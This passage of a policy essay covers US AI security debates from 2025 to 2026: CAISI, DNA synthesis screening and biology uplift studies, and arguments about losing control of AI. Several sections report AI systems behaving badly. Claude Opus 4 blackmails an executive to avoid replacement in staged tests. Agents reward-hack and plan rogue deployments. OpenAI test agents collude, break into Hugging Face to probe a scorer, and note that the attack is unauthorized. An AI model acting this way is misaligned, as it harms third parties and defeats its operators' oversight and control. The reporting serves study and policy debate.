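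CAISI adopted this argument. In February 2026 it launched a standards programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned of "stunted adoption" if people did not trust agents to be reliable, and promised to cement American dominance at the technological frontier. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

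A second version is about accidents. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They feared that an AI disaster would turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. The United States could therefore lose the lead that the administration wanted to protect if it waited for complete evidence of a danger.

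The nuclear comparison is useful but slightly oversimplified. American utilities were already ordering fewer reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident further weakened the industry. A popular and profitable technology might recover from a disaster faster than nuclear power did.

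The two versions also call for different tests. A buyer wants to know whether an agent will do its job this year, and will pay to find out. Buyers have little reason to pay for evidence about a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The market could perhaps provide the first kind of testing, but the second needs a government. Egan and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that AI companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentives to manage national security risks.

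They recommended making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, funding it adequately, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Agencies would rehearse their response to AI incidents with industry, and the government would discuss best practice for handling them with other countries, including adversaries. The White House science office would also prepare a plan to require testing and information-sharing. These requirements would be close to what safety groups had wanted in 2024, but would take effect only if the voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

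The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy applied similar reasoning to research funding. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) argued that reliability and security research was urgently needed to prevent severe harm and to let people deploy AI and enjoy its benefits. They thought uncertainty about which technical research to pursue was holding up progress, so they asked specialists. The CNAS authors thanked O'Brien for comments on their drafts, so the two works are not entirely independent.

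In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists each rated some of 105 research areas on importance and tractability, meaning how likely work on the problem was to pay off. Early warning and monitoring of AI risks ranked especially high. The promising areas included tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks or can deceive people, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents.

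The ranking is a sensible but rough guide for a funder. Each area's score comes from only some of the 53 people, and specialists are likely to think their own field matters. The respondents also judged what research would be valuable, not whether test results persuade anyone to adopt AI.

The survey's title also varied with its audience. The think tank's version, published in May 2025 for Washington readers, is a survey of "AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities". *Expert Survey*, the version for a machine learning conference, is about "AI Safety & Security Research Priorities". Both present the same research agenda, with the same 53 experts and 105 areas, and their openings are nearly identical except that the conference version has "safety" where the other has "reliability".

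There is less evidence for the adoption argument itself. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, cited a poll in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and predicted that low trust would slow its uptake. That is plausible, but people use many products they distrust, and a poll of the public is weak evidence of whether generals will adopt AI. A company may also adopt an AI system that nobody has tested properly, simply because its rivals have done so.

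The argument carries a further risk for safety advocates. If testing makes the armed forces more willing to use AI agents, there will be more agents on military networks, with whatever faults the tests missed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned in February 2025 that the cyber vulnerabilities of frontier models made them dangerous in defence. Officials who pay for testing to speed up adoption may also not welcome a report that advises against adoption.

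### Did the field narrow?

On the day Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy called the change a potentially "dangerous narrowing of focus", because every harm on the British list had a clear perpetrator. It argued that worrying only about misuse was like asking who was flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane was safe. As people hand more decisions to AI systems, a malfunction in a power grid, a financial market or a battle could be devastating even if nobody intended harm.

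The group didn't much mind the word itself. It told American officials that they could copy the British name as long as their institute kept working on technical faults as well as misuse. It also recognised that "safety" had become awkward because some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, which was a highly partisan subject.

When the American institute was renamed, its supporters were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School a month later, instead saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competition.

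Judging by what CAISI has done since, MacKenzie was mostly right about the technical work and Carvao about the priorities. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed for tests in classified settings. Work on weapons and similar dangers has survived. In November 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to measuring uplift, the added ability that AI gives someone attempting a harmful task, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February.

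CAISI has also published work on the science of testing, which is useful for studying any AI risk. NIST lists a CAISI paper on the statistics of AI evaluations and another on monitoring systems after their release. CAISI's research blog covers AI agents that cheat in evaluations. This can happen without an adversary, and it makes every other test result harder to trust.

But the priorities did change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first was the spread of AI through the American economy, and the others were foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Malfunctions could fit under secure deployment, but they were not a separate focus area.

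Public reports show the same tilt. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two bodies worked together again in 2026, but most of the models named in NIST's list since the change are Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Only a handful of the 40 or more evaluations appear there, so outsiders cannot tell how many tested American models for deception or other faults, and how many checked only whether models help with weapons and hacking.

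The best evidence against the Center for AI Policy's fear comes from CAISI's work on incidents. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told the government to prepare for AI systems that fail. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, starts from this passage. The word "fail" covers faults as well as attacks, so the plan gave CAISI a reason to study malfunctions that CAISI's mandate didn't mention.

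In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten practices for AI developers to follow when something goes wrong in training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they deal with agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The practices call for developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government. This is guidance on loss of control, although it doesn't use that term, and an intelligence agency helped write it. But the practices are voluntary, and they followed security incidents that summer in which developers lost control of frontier models, so the change in vocabulary doesn't fully explain why they were issued.

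NIST's longer-term plans also separate faults from attacks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the May workshop led NIST to plan an update to its main guide for handling computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A "possible" second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a system can be technically secure and still do harm. NIST has set no deadline for either.

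## Why did biological weapons become the point of widest agreement?

Biological weapons stayed on the official lists of AI dangers when bias was removed, and safety advocates, defence analysts and AI companies all kept warning about them. On 3 June 2026 many of these people signed an open letter asking Congress to make every company that sells synthetic DNA screen its orders and keep records of them. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, another think tank. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*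 quotes the signatories as calling this "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

### How AI advice could widen the pool of attackers

Making a dangerous virus takes knowledge that few people have, and textbooks contain only part of it. Scientists usually learn from colleagues what to do when an experiment fails. Advocates fear that an AI model could give the same help, which would let more people attempt an attack.

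Their proposed defence has three parts. Testers measure a model's uplift, ideally before its release. Developers then limit access to dangerous knowledge, for instance by training the model to refuse certain questions or by running separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous conversations. Finally, DNA sellers can stop an attacker who has a plan but still needs materials. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how the seller compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

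Screening DNA orders matters partly because safeguards on AI models are unreliable, while a DNA seller's check works the same way whichever model the customer used. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices using AI for biology problems and found that 89.6% had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to control. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, but a skilled user who has the weights can often train such refusals away.

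### A threat that Washington already recognised

Officials already knew that biological weapons were real. The Soviet Union had made them on a large scale, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI, the Pentagon and the health department had worked on the problem for decades, so they saw AI as a new contributor to an old danger. Many of the experts also move between institutions. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biosecurity at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she previously worked at the White House science office and then at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security dangers.

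The threat also comes from a human enemy, such as a terrorist whom police can arrest or a hostile state that a government can threaten, whereas an AI system that escapes its operators has no obvious person behind it. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either, so a senator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still worry about a chatbot that gives a terrorist good laboratory advice.

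The remedies are cheap, at least for the AI industry. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington defence think tank CSIS, calls for "high-return, low-cost" policy, starting with funding for NIST and CAISI. ChinaTalk points out that screening costs AI developers little because the burden falls on DNA sellers. The AI executives who signed the June letter were asking Congress to regulate another industry. They may have been sincere, but their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept similar duties themselves.

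The DNA sellers had their own reasons to sign. They included Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Many manufacturers already screen orders voluntarily, and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security attributes the policy's momentum to industry support, security concerns in both parties, and a series of biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

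Supporters could also easily reconcile screening with the goal of American dominance. When Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, announced a screening bill in February 2026, he promised it would "ensure American leadership in biosecurity". Harvard's Belfer Center recommended universal screening and licensed private auditors for frontier models, while warning against any loss of the "technological dominance" that strengthens national security.

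### What AI models know about virology

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped develop it. Each question offers several statements, and a correct answer identifies all the true ones. Virologists who took the test could spend 15 to 30 minutes on each question and use any resource except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities.

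This result is striking because a novice would otherwise get help with troubleshooting from a colleague. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice who can't tell what has gone wrong in an experiment may not be able to ask the right question or recognise a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues, including staff of SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, therefore tested novices as well as models. They gave 57 people without much biology experience problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several AI models and others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the participants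 who used them, so many participants seem to have used them poorly.

The sample was small, and the participants knew which condition they were in, which might have affected how hard they tried. The study is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but all of the tasks took place on a computer, so it can't show that they could do the work by hand.

Developers have run similar tests. Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. Companies set their own thresholds for stricter safeguards and decide whether a model has crossed them, so a finding of danger is probably more credible than a finding of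 safety, because it goes against the company's interests.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about physical work comes from a randomized trial by the research organisation Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

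The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The trial's main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three. This difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task. The closest to significance was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059).

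So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

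The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

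Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users thought less of the models' help at the end than they had near the start.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for current models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. The participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models released while the trial was running. He proposed a new trial about every six months, since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but he thought a shortage of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money.

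How much the delay matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models can make fewer such mistakes, which is probably the strongest reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026.

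*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. A novice may still be unable to carry out accurate instructions, and only another laboratory trial could measure how well novices do with them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. People may get better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make the models easier to use in a laboratory.

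### Does the focus on novices overstate AI's part?

The trial gives sceptics a reasonable objection. Advocates had cited exam-style results as evidence of danger, but when researchers tested novices in a laboratory, they found little of the danger those results had suggested. The participants even had an easier task than an attacker would, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. Sceptics can therefore argue that AI advice removes one obstacle among many, and that money spent on testing chatbots might do more good elsewhere. METR's author accepts part of this, writing that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

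One reply is that the trial measured only how often people succeed, while the number of attacks also depends on how many people try. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and also doubled the number of attempts, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be 2.8 times as many successes. The participants were paid volunteers, so the trial couldn't show whether AI encourages more people to attempt an attack, and nobody has good evidence on that.

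A better reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer, so AI might help an expert more than a beginner. METR's author also wants trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Until someone runs them, the novice trial can calm fears about amateurs but provides little evidence about a small, well-trained team.

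The objection is also weaker against DNA screening than against tests of AI models. Screening would stop some attackers who had never used AI, so it is worth having even if AI's contribution turns out to be small. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but, by the same reasoning, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

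### From the May 2025 order to the November 2026 policy

US policy on screening synthetic DNA orders predates concern about chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software a few years later, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration told recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that followed its screening framework, but it mostly let sellers certify their own compliance.

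In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published a report that presented biotechnology largely as a contest with China. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* (2026) quotes its warning about genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers". Supporters of screening still found the report useful, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cited it in a short brief on the subject (ARI 2026).

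On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It was mainly about gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, which many Republicans had wanted to restrict since the argument over whether Covid-19 came from a Chinese laboratory. The order also required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and to add a means of enforcing it. AI safety groups supported this policy, but the White House already had its own reasons to pursue it, so the groups can't take much credit for putting screening on the administration's agenda.

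Advocates tried to influence the details of gene synthesis screening rules. In July 2025, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* called for rules covering whole institutions and all federal research funding that involved synthetic DNA. It also asked Congress to put the rules into law so that a later president could not simply drop them.

The AI Action Plan, published the same month, had three main biosecurity items. The table compares them with what the government had done by mid-November 2026.

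| Item in the Action Plan | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federally funded institutions must buy from DNA sellers that screen orders and customers, with real enforcement | The White House issued the policy on 5 November; it takes full effect in October 2027 |
| DNA sellers get a way to share information about suspicious customers | Under the new policy, screening services report flagged orders to federal authorities, which is a different arrangement |
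| CAISI tests frontier AI for national security risks, including biological ones | CAISI has tested many models and published a draft guide to measuring uplift |

Wide agreement evidently did not make biosecurity urgent. The new screening policy arrived 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, and ChinaTalk says the administration had "largely" stopped paying attention to biosecurity in the meantime. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, quoted the open letter when he wrote to the White House science adviser about the danger. He also expressed concern about AI systems that can design DNA (Ossoff 2026).

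The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST will write the standards and test the screening systems with simulated attacks, so suppliers can no longer simply vouch for their own screening. Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

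The policy exempts privately funded laboratories and companies. NIST's duties under it depend on available funding, and a future president could revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, collects similar doubts from American biologists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary screening to verification, but said NIST had much to do in little time without guaranteed funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague. Gronvall noted that it does not apply outside the United States and leaves open other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

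The administration had already acted on the main subject of the May 2025 order, dangerous gain-of-function research. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for it, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The policy covers experiments by established scientists, whereas the AI argument concerns novices.

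Because American law doesn't bind foreign suppliers, the security argument also leads to the unusual conclusion that American security depends partly on China, a rival, screening DNA orders too. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are Chinese, so an attacker might order from abroad. It recommends raising screening in talks with Beijing, since neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

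Funders and advocates have also set their own targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also helped pay for the Active Site trial.

Requiring every American supplier to screen would take an act of Congress. The bill that Cotton introduced with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House also has a bipartisan bill. The signatories of the June letter wanted Congress to act in the current session, but by November NTI was asking for a law early in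 the next one.

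## How could losing control of an AI system threaten the United States?

Advocates have had more trouble presenting loss of control as a threat to the country because it involves no human attacker. Their argument has five steps. The first three have happened at American companies, the fourth has appeared mostly in staged tests, and the fifth is conjecture.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the premise that capable AI agents exist, which few people now dispute. Developers run agents that work on difficult computing problems for days at a time.

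Next, an agent pursues something other than what its operators want, which it can do without malice. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and an agent can learn to earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of a boat-racing program that learned to circle the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers have seen plenty of this narrow kind of misalignment. They have much less evidence that an agent could hold a long-term ambition of its own, though the argument doesn't strictly depend on one.

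The third step is access to networks. Operators provide most of it, because an agent that can't reach email or a company's servers is not very useful. As government agencies adopt AI, agents will reach more sensitive systems. Agents have also obtained access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

An AI agent can resist correction even if nobody has built in a survival instinct. It can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without their developer's permission, but could not make those deployments robust against a serious effort to shut them down.

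The last step is damage on a national scale. An agent that controlled power stations or water systems could shut them down, as human hackers have occasionally done. An agent that summarised reports or passed on orders in a military headquarters could corrupt them, and officers who discovered this would have to doubt everything else on the same network. The government could also lose authority. If a system had money and ran on servers in many countries, no court could shut it down, and officials might have to bargain with it. Van Beek's plea to protect the presidency expressed a version of this fear.

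Three of the five steps have already happened, and the main disagreement is about the last two. The steps are also not independent, because a more capable agent is probably better at getting access, avoiding shutdown and doing damage. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the danger is tiny by multiplying the odds of five doubtful steps.

### Loss of control as a problem for defence planners

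In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the security problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A month later Mitre summarised it for the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. He then listed five problems:

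1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more slowly, in favour of whichever armed forces adopt it best.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might become an independent actor in its own right.
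5. Instability: countries racing towards AGI might misjudge one another and start a war.

The fourth problem brings loss of control into defence planning. Mitre described an AGI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and act across the internet, making decisions with far-reaching consequences. It could be misaligned and do harm that no one intended. In the extreme case, pursuing its objectives would give it a reason to resist people who tried to turn it off. For this Mitre cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee, so the technical idea came directly from the older debate about AI safety.

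The term "artificial entity" was new, though. Defence planners think about actors, what they can do and what they want. By applying the term to an uncontrolled system, Mitre gave planners a way to place it alongside hostile states and terrorist groups. He suggested that the Pentagon judge its next National Defense Strategy against all five problems. A senator who cared only about Chinese wonder weapons would therefore see loss of control on the same list.

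Mitre's short testimony did not estimate how likely any of this was. He called AGI's emergence "plausible" and its timing hotly debated. Mitre and Predd made RAND's case for planning anyway in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, where they wrote that assuming AGI away risked leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". This is a fair argument for writing contingency plans, which cost little, but it wouldn't justify expensive or risky measures without some idea of the odds. RAND had started its AGI work in December 2023, so the work was not a response to Trump's election.

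In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, a country that rushed to build a wonder weapon before its rival would leave its engineers less time to make sure they could control it.

### Rehearsing a "robot insurgency"

RAND tested the scenario with people who might have to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

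The exercise has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

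Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts, and only one was in the third.

The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The players thought these responses ruled each other out, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. They therefore considered it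 very important to find out quickly where an attack came from.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

By the second turn, many players doubted that the government could respond effectively. They didn't know which machines it could shut down or how to do so without harming the public. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted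 a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. In two runs, players argued over whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be infected.

The exercise can't show that such a crisis is likely, because the scenario assumes that the agents have already escaped and spread. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because of its potential scale, and they call AGI hypothetical. Gifts from donors who support AI safety work, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the research, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. The exercise is useful as a test of the government's readiness, since experienced officials could not tell a Chinese attack from an accident, and the wrong guess might have started a war.

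### What the House China committee heard

On 25 June 2025 the argument reached the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition from China. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army. He said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI "until we know it is safe" and announced a bill to that effect, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

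Mark Beall addressed loss of control most directly. He had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, and he now ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was a familiar contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other, which he called "humanity against time", was towards superintelligence, which people might lose control of. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation. He also thought that, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits both sides could verify.

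Beall also made promises that any hawk could support, calling for deregulation and for a military that AI could make "twice as lethal at half the cost". In securitization terms, he was presenting both a rival and an uncontrolled machine as threats that needed exceptional attention.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment with his company's model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in an attempt to preserve itself. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests. Krishnamoorthi then got him to confirm that in another experiment a model had let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced.

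These tests show that a model can carry out the fourth step of the argument when researchers arrange the circumstances. Clark himself said that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. A model trained on a great deal of fiction about scheming computers might also be continuing a familiar plot, though it could still do harm if it had real access.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. Severe risks, he said, could come from Chinese models that nobody had studied in the same way. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Clark had also told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Events the following summer did not support his claim that the problem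 could be managed at home.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked the witnesses for a red line. Beall said it was the point where an AI system could build its own successors, and that the government had to get involved in testing there. Clark said nobody would want the next system designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor, but she ran out of time and requested written answers.

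Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he still worried that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark compared safety features to the seat belts and airbags that helped sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who headed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, disagreed. Asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, he said "absolutely", and that he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong.

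Members of both parties evidently took loss of control seriously at the hearing. But they spent more time on chips, energy and jobs, and nobody challenged the premise that the United States had to win.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test required each agent to break into a piece of software in a particular way and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

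OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that nobody had realised were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes the scale of the attack. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone, so testing one agent by itself would have underestimated the danger.

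According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. They then returned to OpenAI's network and took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

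METR concluded from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. The agents had found a way to cheat within hours, but they assumed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. The scorer did not make that check, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. This is probably the most worrying detail in either account, because a rule is a poor safeguard if an agent can state it but doesn't follow it.

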